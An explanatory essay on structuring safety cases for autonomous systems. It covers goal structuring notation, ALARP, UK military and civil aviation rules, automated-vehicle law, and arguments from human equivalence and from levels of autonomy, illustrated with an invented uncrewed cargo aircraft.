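# Structuring safety cases for autonomous systems: human equivalence, levels of autonomy and explicit rationale

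## Safety cases and the problem of structuring one for an autonomous system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write it for a regulator, or for whoever is accountable for the risk, and revise it for as long as the system is in service. Firms in nuclear power, defence and rail have long used safety cases. In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) cited a car safety standard and draft American guidance on infusion pumps as newer examples of their adoption.

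An autonomous system is one that can take decisions without direct human control for some or all of its operation. Safety cases for such systems are hard to organise because a conventional case assumes a good deal about the human operator. Without an operator, the argument has to address those assumptions elsewhere, and it isn't obvious where.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that needs further claims or evidence to support it, such as "the brakes stop this train within 800 metres". Evidence is any information that bears on the claims, such as test results, failure analyses, inspection reports and service records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and it is often missing in practice. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) complained that some safety cases he had reviewed contained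 hundreds of pages of failure tables but little explanation of how the tables related to the safety objectives, which left the reader to guess. He added that a company may have a document called the safety case without having a safety case.

Kelly was also careful about two words that are easy to skip. "Acceptably" is there because nobody can reach absolute safety, so the writer has to say what level of risk counts as tolerable. And the environment is there because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting. (He invites the reader to try arguing that a house-brick is safe.)

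Safety case practice owes much to two British disasters of 1988, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform and the rail collision at Clapham. According to Kelly, the people responsible knew something about safety and had standards, but failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly. Regulators responded by making operators and developers responsible for arguing that their systems were safe.

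### Writing the argument down

Most safety cases are written in prose, much of which is hard to follow. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation from the University of York, is the best-known remedy. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and an item of evidence is a "solution". A "strategy" is the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones, for example by addressing hazards one at a time. (A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its environment.) "Context" is the information needed to interpret a claim, such as the list of hazards or the definition of a tolerable failure rate. An "assumption" is something the writer takes as given, and a "justification" is a statement of why a particular choice is reasonable.

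Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, draw a small and deliberately simplified example, about a control system. In words it comes to this:

- Claim: the control system is safe.
  - Claim: the designers have eliminated every identified hazard or mitigated it sufficiently. Context: a hazard analysis supplies the list, and a further document sets the tolerable rates.
    - Claim: hazard 1 can no longer occur.
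    - Claim: hazard 2 has a probability below one in a million per year. Justification: that is the limit for catastrophic hazards.
    - Claim: hazard 3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year.
    - Evidence for these claims: a fault tree analysis, which works back from a hazard to the failures that could cause it, and a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof about the software.
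  - Claim: the developers wrote the software with a rigour that suits the hazards. Context: guidelines for each "integrity level", a grade of rigour.
    - Claim: the main protection system meets level 4. Evidence: records of the process.
    - Claim: the backup protection system meets the less strict level 2. Evidence: records of the process.

The main benefit of setting out the argument this way is that anyone who doubts the conclusion can say which line they doubt. Kelly reports that firms using GSN find that engineers, assessors and regulators agree sooner on how to argue a case. But the notation doesn't make a bad argument good. The claim near the top of the example covers only "identified" hazards, so if the hazard analysis missed one, every line beneath that claim can be true and the system can still be dangerous. The software branch also offers a different kind of support from the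 hazard branch, since it concerns how people built the system rather than what the system does. According to Kelly, safety engineers typically treat arguments from process as the weaker kind, though they use them widely.

### Rules, goals and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Under rule-based certification, a regulator writes requirements and the operator claims safety by meeting them. Kelly observes that each rule is a compressed safety argument made by a third party. The regulator believes that compliance brings some degree of safety, but usually doesn't record why. This works well as long as the new system resembles the ones the regulator had in mind. A rule about the view from a cockpit window, for example, exists so that the pilot can see other aircraft. It can't be applied to an aircraft without a cockpit, even though that aircraft still needs a way to detect others.

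In a goal-based regime, the regulator sets the outcome and the supplier must argue that the system achieves it. Defence Standard 00-56, which sets safety requirements for what the UK Ministry of Defence buys, adopted this approach in its third issue, dated December 2004. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes how the ministry stopped mandating specific processes and asked suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases that contain explicit arguments and compelling evidence. A fourth issue, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), clarified the text and dropped the "interim" label. The change gave suppliers flexibility but removed the template that a list of rules provides. That matters little for a pump or a radar, where suppliers can draw on decades of earlier safety cases, but suppliers of autonomous aircraft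 had very few earlier cases to follow.

A goal also needs a threshold. The British threshold is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the operator to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The current issue of the standard, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), follows the national safety regulator in dividing risks into three bands. If a risk is broadly acceptable and no group or individual bears an unusually high share of it, the operator can demonstrate ALARP by following current codes and good practice. If a risk is tolerable only if ALARP, the operator must follow good practice, take further measures, and show that doing anything more would be grossly disproportionate. The operator must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost.

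The word "grossly" is meant to make the test favour safety, so the operator must still take a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

Kelly and McDermid turned ALARP into a reusable GSN pattern. For each tolerable risk, the case must claim that the hazard has to be there because it comes with some benefit, that the designers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would require disproportionate expense. The last claim needs an agreed definition of "disproportionate". Without one, they warn, a project can put very different amounts of effort into risks of the same size.

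### What UK defence rules require now

One of the two documents that matter most for an aircraft is the defence standard now numbered 00-056, which has been at Issue 8 since October 2023. It binds contractors through their contracts with the UK Ministry of Defence. The main change in Issue 8 was to turn every "should" among the requirements into "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity, though the ministry and a contractor can still agree to remove requirements that don't fit the job. A contractor supplies safety cases for its part of the work, but only the officials whom the ministry names as accountable can judge that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and tolerable.

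The other document is *RA 1205*, a regulatory article on air system safety cases from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying. It is also at Issue 8, which dates from 2022, and the May 2026 contents list in the Authority's *1000 Series (GEN) Regulatory Articles* still includes the article.

RA 1205 applies to aircraft on, or on their way to, the UK Military Aircraft Register. The safety case must show that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its users operate it safely, within a defined context. It therefore covers training, personnel and organisation as well as equipment. This breadth was deliberate. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) had noted that people used the term "safety case" inconsistently and that managing one could often remain a matter for the equipment team. Each case has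 one owner at a time. Once the aircraft is flying, the owner must review the case at least every twelve months, and again after events such as a design change, an accident or a change in how the aircraft is used.

In its guidance, the Military Aviation Authority puts argument ahead of evidence and treats evidence without argument as meaningless, "regardless of the quality or quantity of that evidence".

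The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1600*, reissued in November 2025, sorts uncrewed aircraft into categories by the risk they pose. Aircraft in the two higher categories, Specific S2 and Certified, need a safety case under RA 1205, but the lightest ones, which weigh under 25 kg and never fly more than 2,000 metres from the remote pilot, do not. In *RA1606 Issue 3*, the Authority judges that Certified aircraft pose a risk to life similar to that of crewed aviation, and it regulates them in nearly the same way.

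### The running example: an uncrewed cargo aircraft

This example and its numbers are invented. An uncrewed cargo aircraft flies between two sites, crossing a road and passing near a small airfield. A human supervisor watches it remotely and is expected to intervene when needed, but looks after several other aircraft at the same time. The fleet flies 10,000 hours a year. The crewed aircraft it replaces have one serious collision per 100,000 flight hours, so a crewed fleet flying the same hours would have one about every ten years on average.

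Suppose the uncrewed aircraft matched the crewed collision rate exactly and a better sensor would halve it. Expected collisions across the fleet would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, or one fewer every twenty years. Even though the aircraft already matched its predecessor, ALARP would require the operator to fit the sensor unless fitting and maintaining it for twenty years cost grossly more than preventing one serious collision is worth.

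If this were a British military aircraft and its two sites were more than a couple of kilometres apart, it would fall into Specific S2 or Certified and would need a safety case. It would also face an airspace restriction that directly affects the airfield. The Military Aviation Authority requires a Specific S2 aircraft flying beyond the remote pilot's sight in British airspace to stay in segregated airspace, where other traffic is kept out. A Certified aircraft must do the same unless it can detect and avoid other aircraft by itself when its control link fails. Both provisions compensate for having no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft. Segregation removes the need for a lookout, whereas a detect-and-avoid capability has to be built and proved.

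### What the pilot used to supply

Take one hazard on the route. A light aircraft has just left the small airfield and is on a converging course.

The safety case for the crewed cargo aircraft can address collision avoidance fairly easily. The radio works, the windows give a proper view, and the pilot is licensed and trained in lookout and avoidance. Certificates and training records provide the evidence. The case doesn't need to specify how far away the pilot must notice the other aircraft, how sure she must be before she turns, or what she should do if the other pilot turns the same way. It also doesn't need to specify when a string of small oddities, such as haze, a garbled radio call and a fuel reading slightly off, becomes a reason to go back. The case depends on pilots to handle all of this, but their ability to do so didn't have to be designed, so nobody had to write requirements for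 it.

RA 1205 illustrates the habit. To explain how an in-service case differs from one for test flying, the Military Aviation Authority sketches a possible argument for worldwide operations in poor weather, based on a fully substantiated safety assessment of the equipment, a formal release to service, and an aircraft flown by "any qualified front line crew, regardless of experience". This argument is sensible for a crewed aircraft. Every hazard that the equipment assessment doesn't close off is left to the crew, and the argument relies on their being qualified to deal with all of them.

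Written standards for pilots leave out most of what aviation requires of them, which is ordinary human sense. The standards are fairly detailed, with syllabuses, examinations and rules of the air, and RA 1205 explicitly requires a safety case to address human factors. But in a flying test, the examiner watches a candidate perform a few manoeuvres and infers that she will cope with thousands of situations that never came up. The inference is reasonable because the candidate is a person, and examiners know roughly how people who can fly those manoeuvres will behave when a glider appears or an animal is on the runway. Software that flew the same test perfectly would not justify that inference.

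A common GSN pattern, which Kelly and McDermid call a functional breakdown, argues that a system is safe because each of its safety-related functions is safe and the functions don't interact in a hazardous way. The pattern works only if the list of functions is complete. For a crewed aircraft, engineers can get the list from the equipment, but that list leaves out the pilot's judgements, such as whether a gap in the traffic is wide enough or whether the engine sounds wrong. If a team reuses the crewed aircraft's case and replaces the pilot with a flight computer, the diagram will omit these judgements but look as complete as before.

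Some of what the computer does can be formally proved correct. Denney and colleagues built part of a preliminary safety case for the Swift, a NASA uncrewed aircraft. They wrote the upper levels by hand and generated the lower ones automatically from formal proofs about the flight software, down to the control of the ailerons. Proof is possible there because engineers can state mathematically what a correct aileron command is. Nobody has a comparable formula for a sensible decision about a converging aircraft whose pilot may or may not have seen the uncrewed one. It is mostly decisions of this kind that make an autonomous system's safety hard to argue, and better proofs of the control software don't address them.

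Britain's Military Aviation Authority allows uncrewed aircraft in every category to operate autonomously, provided that procedures cover "the activities the RP is not directly controlling" (RP being the remote pilot), including emergencies such as a lost link. The operator must work out what those procedures should contain. The authority's definition of autonomous operation is also narrow. It counts an operation as autonomous only if the remote pilot is unable to intervene, and it excludes emergency procedures. By that definition, the cargo aircraft isn't operating autonomously while its supervisor has a working link, even if he is busy with another aircraft and the machine is making every decision. The broader definition is more useful for the safety case, because human judgement is missing whether or not the supervisor is able to intervene.

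*Structuring Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2008) compares three ways of organising a safety case. A human-equivalence argument holds that the system is acceptably safe because it performs at least as well as an accepted human operator. For the cargo aircraft, the obvious benchmark is the crewed rate of one serious collision per 100,000 hours. An autonomy-level argument assigns the system a level on a published autonomy scale and shows that it has the capabilities that level requires. For the cargo aircraft, these might include avoiding traffic without waiting for its shared supervisor. An explicit-rationale argument starts from an official safety guide, states why following each of its rules reduces risk, and gives evidence for that reason. For example, the case would include a rule about lost links along with an account of what could happen over the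 road if nobody followed it.

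## Arguing that the system performs as well as a human operator

Written out in full, the human-equivalence argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Society accepts human operation of this task as tolerably safe.
2. The system does at least as well as a human operator in the respects that matter for safety.
3. Nothing else that bears on safety has changed.
4. So the system is tolerably safe.

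In conversation, people tend to reduce the argument to its second premise ("it's as safe as a pilot"), but it fails without the other two. If people already considered crewed cargo flights over the road unacceptable, matching their safety would not justify flying without a crew. And if the operator saves so much on crews that it flies three times as often, the same collision rate per flight will produce three times as many collisions.

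The conclusion is also fairly modest, because in the British scheme a tolerable risk still has to be ALARP.

### The case for comparing with people

Anyone who argues that a system is safe without comparing it to a human operator has to name a tolerable collision rate and defend it, which is uncomfortable because it means defending a number of deaths. The comparison avoids this. People who use the road and the airfield already tolerate the crewed aircraft's collision rate, and the operator of the uncrewed aircraft is asking them to accept a rate no higher than that.

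The comparison also shifts the burden of explanation. Somebody who accepts the crewed flights but rejects uncrewed ones with the same record has to say what the difference is. There may well be one, but it isn't enough to point out that the new aircraft will sometimes crash, since the old one did too. Refusing a system that is slightly better than people also costs lives. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, cite an estimate that introducing self-driving vehicles as soon as they are slightly safer than traditional ones would mean 500,000 fewer road deaths over fifty years than a more conservative policy. (They go on to criticise this way of reasoning.)

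Ordinary people can follow the comparison too, up to a point. The British government commissioned six workshops on how safe a self-driving car should be, and *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) describes the results. Participants tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. They gave moderate support to "careful and competent" human driving as a benchmark, and more once they understood that it was a higher standard than average driving, but they often found the phrase ambiguous. Although they could easily say what a good driver does, they might not agree on whether a particular machine drives as well as one.

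### Three meanings of "as good as"

"As good as a pilot" can mean at least three things, and a safety case will be hard to check if it doesn't specify which one.

The outcome version compares accident rates. For the cargo aircraft, its top claims would be:

- Claim: the uncrewed aircraft has no more than one serious collision per 100,000 flight hours.
  - Claim: this was the rate for crewed aircraft on comparable routes and in comparable weather.
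  - Claim: the uncrewed aircraft's rate is no higher, after allowing for the uncertainty in both figures.

The task version compares performance at each part of the job:

- Claim: the uncrewed aircraft performs every safety-related task of the crew at least as well as a licensed crew.
  - Claim: the list of tasks is complete, and includes judgements as well as actions.
  - Claim: the aircraft detects converging traffic as early and as reliably as a crew would in the same visibility.
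  - Claim: after an engine failure, it picks a landing place at least as well as a crew would.
  - Claim: it performs each task this well even when several arise at once.

The scenario version compares the aircraft's behaviour with that of a model human in a fixed set of situations. The model is a written specification of how a competent pilot reacts, such as how far away she notices traffic and how long she takes to turn:

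- Claim: in every agreed scenario, the aircraft avoids each collision that the model pilot would avoid.
  - Claim: the scenarios cover the dangerous situations that can arise on the route.
  - Claim: the model pilot reacts as a careful and competent real one would.
  - Claim: the aircraft does at least as well as the model in simulation and flight trials.

The same aircraft can pass under one of these versions and fail under another. Suppose a light aircraft approaches head-on in haze at a closing speed of 100 metres per second. The model pilot sees it at 2,000 metres, twenty seconds before impact. She takes twelve seconds to recognise the danger and begin a turn, leaving eight to avoid a collision. The uncrewed aircraft detects the traffic at 1,500 metres, fifteen seconds before impact, but begins its turn after two seconds, leaving thirteen. It passes the scenario comfortably but fails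 the task claim about early detection.

It's fair to reply that the task list was badly written, because what matters is the time left for the turn. But then somebody has to decide which human abilities matter for safety and which are just how humans happen to do the job, because the phrase "as good as a pilot" doesn't specify this.

The outcome version avoids the problem because it lets strengths offset weaknesses. An aircraft that never gets tired can do worse than a pilot does in haze and still match the crewed rate. It also doesn't depend on anyone's list of tasks or scenarios. But establishing a rate this low takes a very large number of flight hours, which a new aircraft hasn't flown. A team can argue the task and scenario versions before the aircraft enters service, but only for the tasks and scenarios that somebody thought of, and software can fail in ways that no pilot would.

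### What regulators have written

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (CAP 722, 2024) contains a policy of equivalence for British civil aviation. Uncrewed civil aircraft must meet "at least the same safety and operational standards as manned aircraft" when carrying out the same type of operation in the same airspace. They therefore "must not present or create a greater hazard to persons, property, vehicles or vessels", in the air or on the ground, than crewed aircraft of an equivalent class or category.

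The words "as a result" imply that meeting the same standards leads to the same hazard. That is true only if the standards include everything that kept the hazard low. For crewed aircraft, much of this was the pilot's common sense, which the standards mostly leave out. A safety case for the cargo aircraft should therefore support "same standards" and "no greater hazard" as separate claims.

The authority qualifies the comparison by reasoning that, with nobody on board, the consequences of an accident depend purely on where it happens. It therefore concentrates on the risk to third parties and expects more proof where that risk is greater. CAP 722 also cites Article 8 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, which involves no comparison. Under Article 8, states undertake to control pilotless flights in regions open to civil aircraft so as to "obviate danger to civil aircraft". Taken literally, this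 standard is stricter than equivalence, because crewed aircraft don't meet it among themselves.

CAP 722 is guidance rather than regulation, though the Civil Aviation Authority intends every requirement in it to reflect either a regulation or an accepted means of complying with one. The authority's catalogue entry, *CAP 722* (2024), still listed the second amendment of the ninth edition, from April 2024, as current in June 2026. The guidance doesn't apply to military aircraft. A civil version of the cargo aircraft might fall into the Certified category, which is for operations as risky as crewed aviation. The authority's *Flying in the certified category* explains that it will regulate this category on the principles of the rules for crewed aircraft until Britain has specific rules for it. Britain's rules for the category were still unpublished in early 2025.

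For cars, Parliament wrote the comparison into law. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make the safety of authorised vehicles "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without these vehicles.

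Matching careful drivers and making the roads safer are separate aims, and a fleet could achieve either without the other. Vehicles that drove as well as careful drivers could still make the roads more dangerous if they mostly replaced train journeys. If they mostly replaced drunk drivers, they could make the roads safer even while driving slightly worse than careful ones.

Section 2 was still not in force in August 2026, and the government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement. The Department for Transport's draft, published on 17 June 2026, sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, omitting "or higher than", and describes this as a minimum. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, said the consultation would end on 9 September and the final statement should reach Parliament in 2027.

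The draft's ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and being predictable to other road users. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Early deployments will be too small to show whether vehicles meet such a target, and the right benchmark varies between types of road. Collision figures also become available too late to help with a decision about authorisation, whereas assessors can test behaviour beforehand. The agency that runs British driving tests has already helped to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles.

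The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. This inference is the weakest step in the British scheme, for the same reason that a perfect flying test by software would prove little. As a safeguard, the transport secretary must monitor the fleet and report every year on how far it meets the Act's two aims. Britain therefore plans to allow vehicles onto the road based on their behaviour and check the outcomes afterwards. That seems reasonable if the first fleets are small enough that the check happens before they can do much harm.

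The United Nations has adopted similar wording. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules consist of two instruments under two treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to implement through its own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The other is a UN Regulation on the approval of vehicles, provisionally numbered 185. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to the treaty that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

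The draft UN Regulation required automated driving systems, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) lists a second requirement, that the system must not create unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users. Manufacturers must demonstrate both in a safety case rather than through fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

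The phrase "general concept" leaves the choice between versions open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance Britain proposed in May 2026, under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the comparison, whether through a reference driver or through behaviours. Another proposed amendment, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the human driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and does not presume that any one approach is better. This lets manufacturers choose the method that suits their evidence, but two of them could both claim to match a competent and careful driver and mean quite different things.

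The new rules don't cover automated lane keeping. Inside Global Tech lists it among the driver assistance systems that have their own regulations, in this case UN Regulation 157.

### Which human?

When the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland reviewed the law on automated vehicles, they put forward three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport, everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In a later consultation, 56% of respondents supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it.

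Comparing the system with all human operators can give a different result from comparing it only with those who are rested and following the rules. Suppose crewed cargo aircraft had ten serious collisions in a million flight hours, and overtired or rule-breaking crews flew 100,000 of those hours and had four of the collisions. The other crews had six collisions in 900,000 hours, or one per 150,000. An uncrewed aircraft with one collision per 100,000 hours would match the average for all crews but have one and a half times the collision rate of the rested, rule-following crews.

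Careful crews are a better baseline than average ones, because the argument depends on society accepting the human performance used for comparison. Average performance includes behaviour that society doesn't accept. Society prosecutes drunk drivers and grounds pilots who break the rules, so an operator can't cite the accidents those people cause as an accepted level of risk. The department takes a similar position in its tenth principle, under which comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

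The drawback of "careful and competent" is that it doesn't define a group of drivers whose collision rate could be measured, because most drivers are careful on some days and less so on others. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the phrase comes from the legal benchmark for judging human driving. A court can use it to judge what a driver did at a particular junction. It therefore suits the task and scenario versions, where an assessor looks at pieces of driving much as a court does, but there is good reason to be wary of any accident rate quoted for it.

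Some proposals set the standard higher than an ordinary driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment for lane-keeping systems that defines the careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. One participant in the British workshops suggested using the advanced driving test, and the others liked the idea. Both proposals replace the vague phrase "careful and competent" with a standard that people already know how to test. But they also move away from the original appeal to what society accepts, since society lets millions of people drive who would fail the advanced test.

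Sometimes there is no human operator to compare the system with. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) gives the example of remote regions with too few clinicians, where an autonomous diagnostic system might not replace any existing human capability. The question is then whether the system's risk is justified when the alternative is no diagnosis. The same problem could arise for the cargo aircraft if the operator introduces it on a route where goods used to go by van. Matching a pilot is then irrelevant to people on the ground, who used to face a risk from vans but none from above.

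### Acceptable, or only tolerated?

The premise that society accepts human performance is questionable. In January 2026 the British government set a target of cutting the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035. It wouldn't need such a target if it considered present human driving acceptable. People tolerate these deaths and injuries because they want to travel and, until recently, had no alternative to human drivers.

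Choosing careful drivers as the baseline partly addresses this, since it excludes the worst of what the government is trying to eliminate. But some of the reasons for tolerating human error may not apply to machines. Menon and Alexander point out that people judge a driver's split-second decision by the conditions in which she made it, and generally don't blame her for choosing wrongly unless she was negligent. Engineers decide how a machine will react months earlier, at a desk, so the public may reasonably expect them to do better. Drivers and pilots also share the danger they create, whereas a developer who has taken over nearly all the decisions does not.

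A defender of equivalence can reply that these points concern blame rather than risk. For a motorist under the flight path, being killed by a designer's mistake is no worse than being killed by an operator's.

Matching human drivers may still not be enough for the public. A study by DG Cities, which the department cites, found that making automated vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. Such attitudes are relevant because a safety case has to show that a system is *acceptably* safe. But a survey about hypothetical vehicles is weak evidence of what people will accept once they have lived with real ones.

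### What else changes when the human leaves

The premise that nothing else has changed is the easiest to forget, and it is rarely true. Cheaper flights are likely to mean more flights. If the cargo fleet flew 30,000 hours a year instead of 10,000 at the crewed collision rate, expected collisions would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, although each flight would be as safe as before. CAP 722 compares operations of the same type in the same airspace, so that comparison may not reveal this increase. The second aim of the Automated Vehicles Act would cover the equivalent problem on the roads, because it concerns road safety in the whole country.

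Comparing one automated vehicle with one human driver won't reveal how the new system affects other people. One respondent to the British government's call for evidence warned that overcautious automated vehicles might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively. Menon and Alexander add that automated vehicles could cause traffic jams, for instance by all following the same route, and that jams can delay ambulances.

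The most serious change is in who bears the risk. Suppose that in a million flight hours, the crewed cargo aircraft had six serious collisions with other aircraft and four with people or vehicles on the ground. The uncrewed aircraft is much better at avoiding traffic but worse at choosing where to come down after an engine failure, so it has two collisions in the air and seven on the ground. The total falls from ten to nine, so the outcome version of the argument succeeds. But the risk to people on the ground rises by 75%, and they don't benefit from the improved safety of pilots who use the airfield.

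Menon and Alexander argue that anyone who transfers risk from some people to others must justify the transfer explicitly, even if the total risk falls. They imagine a vehicle that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone. They also raise the problem of consent, since the people exposed to the risk may not know how the system makes its choices, or even that it is in use.

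They don't conclude that every transfer of risk is wrong. Compulsory vaccination reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people, and many societies consider it justified. A rule that nobody's risk may rise would also be unworkable, because if the groups compared are small enough, somebody is nearly always slightly worse off.

A more practical reply is to add a claim for each group with a distinct exposure to risk. For the cargo aircraft, these groups would be people in other aircraft, people on the road and people at the two sites. CAP 722 arguably requires this already, since an aircraft that is more dangerous to vehicles on the ground presents a greater hazard, however safe it is for other aircraft. The British draft for cars is less clear. The Department for Transport states in its commentary that overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group's safety, but the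 principle itself only requires "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which permits some increase and doesn't specify how much.

Copying human behaviour would also limit the transfer of risk. If a system acts as a person would, the risks it poses to different people should stay in roughly the same proportions, even if all of them fall. This favours the scenario version. But copying also preserves human habits that might be hard to justify, and engineers have to defend a habit once they have written it into software. Menon and Alexander mention a vehicle that keeps closer to a small car on one side than to a truck on the other. Human drivers typically do this too, and it protects the vehicle's own occupants at the expense of the people in the small car.

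### Equal to a human, but not ALARP

Equivalence and ALARP answer different questions, which is why matching the crewed aircraft didn't excuse the cargo operator from considering the better sensor.

The level of safety that was ALARP for a crewed aircraft gives little indication of what is ALARP for an autonomous one, so an equally safe autonomous aircraft may not be ALARP. What is reasonably practicable depends on what engineers can do to the system in question. The operator of a crewed aircraft could train its pilots, limit their hours and give them better instruments, but it couldn't give them all-round vision or correct a bad habit in every pilot overnight. The operator of an autonomous one can do something close to both, perhaps cheaply.

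Several respondents to the British consultations thought the careful and competent standard too low for similar reasons. The department replied that nobody has defined or measured a higher standard, and that adopting one would go beyond the international rules and delay vehicles that could save lives. These are decent reasons not to raise the standard for entry. They are much weaker against ALARP, which doesn't require a definition of a superhuman driver. It applies to one available measure at a time, such as a second sensor or a lower speed near the airfield.

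In its comments on draft European rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed the comparison with competent and careful driving but asked regulators to review the minimum threshold periodically and make it stricter over time. Otherwise, the human baseline would stay the same while the technology improves.

ALARP doesn't determine how risk should be distributed either. Menon and Alexander explain that several designs of the same system can all be ALARP while balancing individual risks differently. Making a car's object detection more sensitive reduces the chance that it misses something but increases the chance that it brakes for an object that isn't there. The cargo aircraft's traffic detector involves the same trade-off. A more sensitive setting protects the airfield's light aircraft but causes more needless swerves over the road, and the operator has to justify the setting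 both to the people in those aircraft and to the people on the road.

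## Deriving required capabilities from a level of autonomy

An autonomy-level argument doesn't need a human baseline. The steps are:

1. Choose a published scheme of autonomy levels.
2. Assign the system a level.
3. List the capabilities that the level implies.
4. Turn each capability into a claim.
5. Supply evidence for each claim.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. A few schemes describe the capabilities expected at each level, but most describe only how people and machines share the work, so engineers have to infer the capabilities. For example, if nobody approves a system's decisions before it acts, the system must either catch its own bad decisions or make them very rarely. Engineers have to state this requirement in the safety case even if the scheme leaves it out.

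### The case for using levels

Assigning a level requires the team to state who now makes the decisions, which helps to expose the gap that the pilot's judgements leave in a reused safety case. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, found a similar gap in its own rules. According to its new code for autonomous ships, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), the existing rules assume at least a minimum crew on board. A ship counts as autonomous under the code if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform; more automation is not enough by itself.

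A level of autonomy also indicates how much evidence to demand. Suppose the cargo aircraft's software proposes a dangerous turn in one traffic encounter out of 1,000, and a supervisor who has to approve every turn rejects nine out of ten of these. The aircraft then makes a dangerous turn in one encounter out of 10,000. If the aircraft turns without approval, the software has to be ten times better to achieve the same rate, and the safety case needs evidence that it is.

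The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) reasons similarly about the AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs formal qualification, with a rigour that matches the risk.

Levels can also give buyers and regulators a shared language. A buyer can put a level in a contract and compare bids for roughly the same thing, and a regulator can publish one set of expectations for a whole class of systems. Arguing each case separately is slow. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) points out that most trials of autonomous vessels have relied on case-by-case arguments for limited conditions, which don't carry over easily from one vessel to the next.

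### What the schemes measure

The best-known scheme comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT on the remote control of undersea vehicles. They listed ten ways in which a human and a computer could share a decision:

1. The human does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the human needn't follow.
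4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if he asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if it decides that he should know.
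10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the human.

This scale measures who decides, who can veto, and what the system tells the human. It doesn't measure how hard the task is, so even a device as simple as a thermostat ranks near the top.

In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published an eleven-level scale for uncrewed aircraft that comes closer to measuring ability. Level 0 is a remotely piloted aircraft, level 1 follows a mission planned in advance, and level 2 can change its mission. At level 3 the aircraft responds robustly to faults and events as they happen, and at level 4 it adapts to them. Levels 5 and 6 concern coordination and cooperation between several aircraft, levels 7 to 9 concern increasing knowledge of a battle, and level 10 is full autonomy. For each level, Clough described what the aircraft must perceive,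 analyse, decide and do. This makes his scale the easiest to use for the third step of the argument, but it is meant for combat aircraft, and a cargo aircraft that flies alone could become far safer without getting past level 4.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led work on a third scheme, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It combines how little human interaction a system needs, how complex its mission is and how difficult its environment is. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) adopted the ALFUS definitions, under which engineers can assign levels to individual tasks as well as whole missions.

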